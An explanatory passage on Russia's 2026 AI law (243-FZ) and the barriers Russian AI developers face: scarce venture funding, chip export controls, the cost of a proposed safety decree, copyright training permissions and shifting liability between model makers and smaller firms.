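Russia relied on light rules until July 2026. Even so, *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy Kesarev, describes the targets of the state AI programme as designed for catching up. It lists sanctions, export restrictions and a sharp drop in venture investment among the barriers that have grown since February 2022. Russian AI regulation did not cause these three barriers, and Law 243-FZ does not remove them.

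Capital for AI is scarce in Russia. According to the Gaidar Institute, venture investment in the field rose from $48.6 million in 2024 to $70.7 million in 2025, when it made up nearly half of the country's venture market. The increase came before the law, so the law cannot explain it. For comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Unlike start-ups, Sber and Yandex can pay for models out of their own revenue, which the venture figures exclude.

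Chips are the other constraint. American and allied export controls stop Russian companies from buying the most advanced AI processors openly, and buying through intermediaries is slower and more expensive. The law may make the shortage worse, because a sovereign or national model has to serve users from data centres in Russia and its developer cannot rent capacity abroad for that work.

Still, rules can add to these costs. In August 2026 the ministry drafted a decree that would make it the main authority on AI safety, and CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) put the cost at 3 billion roubles. At July's exchange rate that is about $39 million, more than half of what venture investors put into Russian AI in 2025. The comparison is rough because large online retailers would probably bear part of the cost, but it suggests that businesses had reason to worry about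 the March draft. Permission to train on copyrighted works, however, should save developers money and legal trouble if they can qualify for sovereign or national status.

The effect of dropping the liability rules is less clear. A model company gains, because nobody can use the draft's right of recourse against it. A small firm that builds on the model escapes the duty to prove that it took exhaustive measures, but loses that right of recourse. If a bank can dictate the firm's contract and the model company can dictate the model's licence, the firm may have to bear the whole loss.
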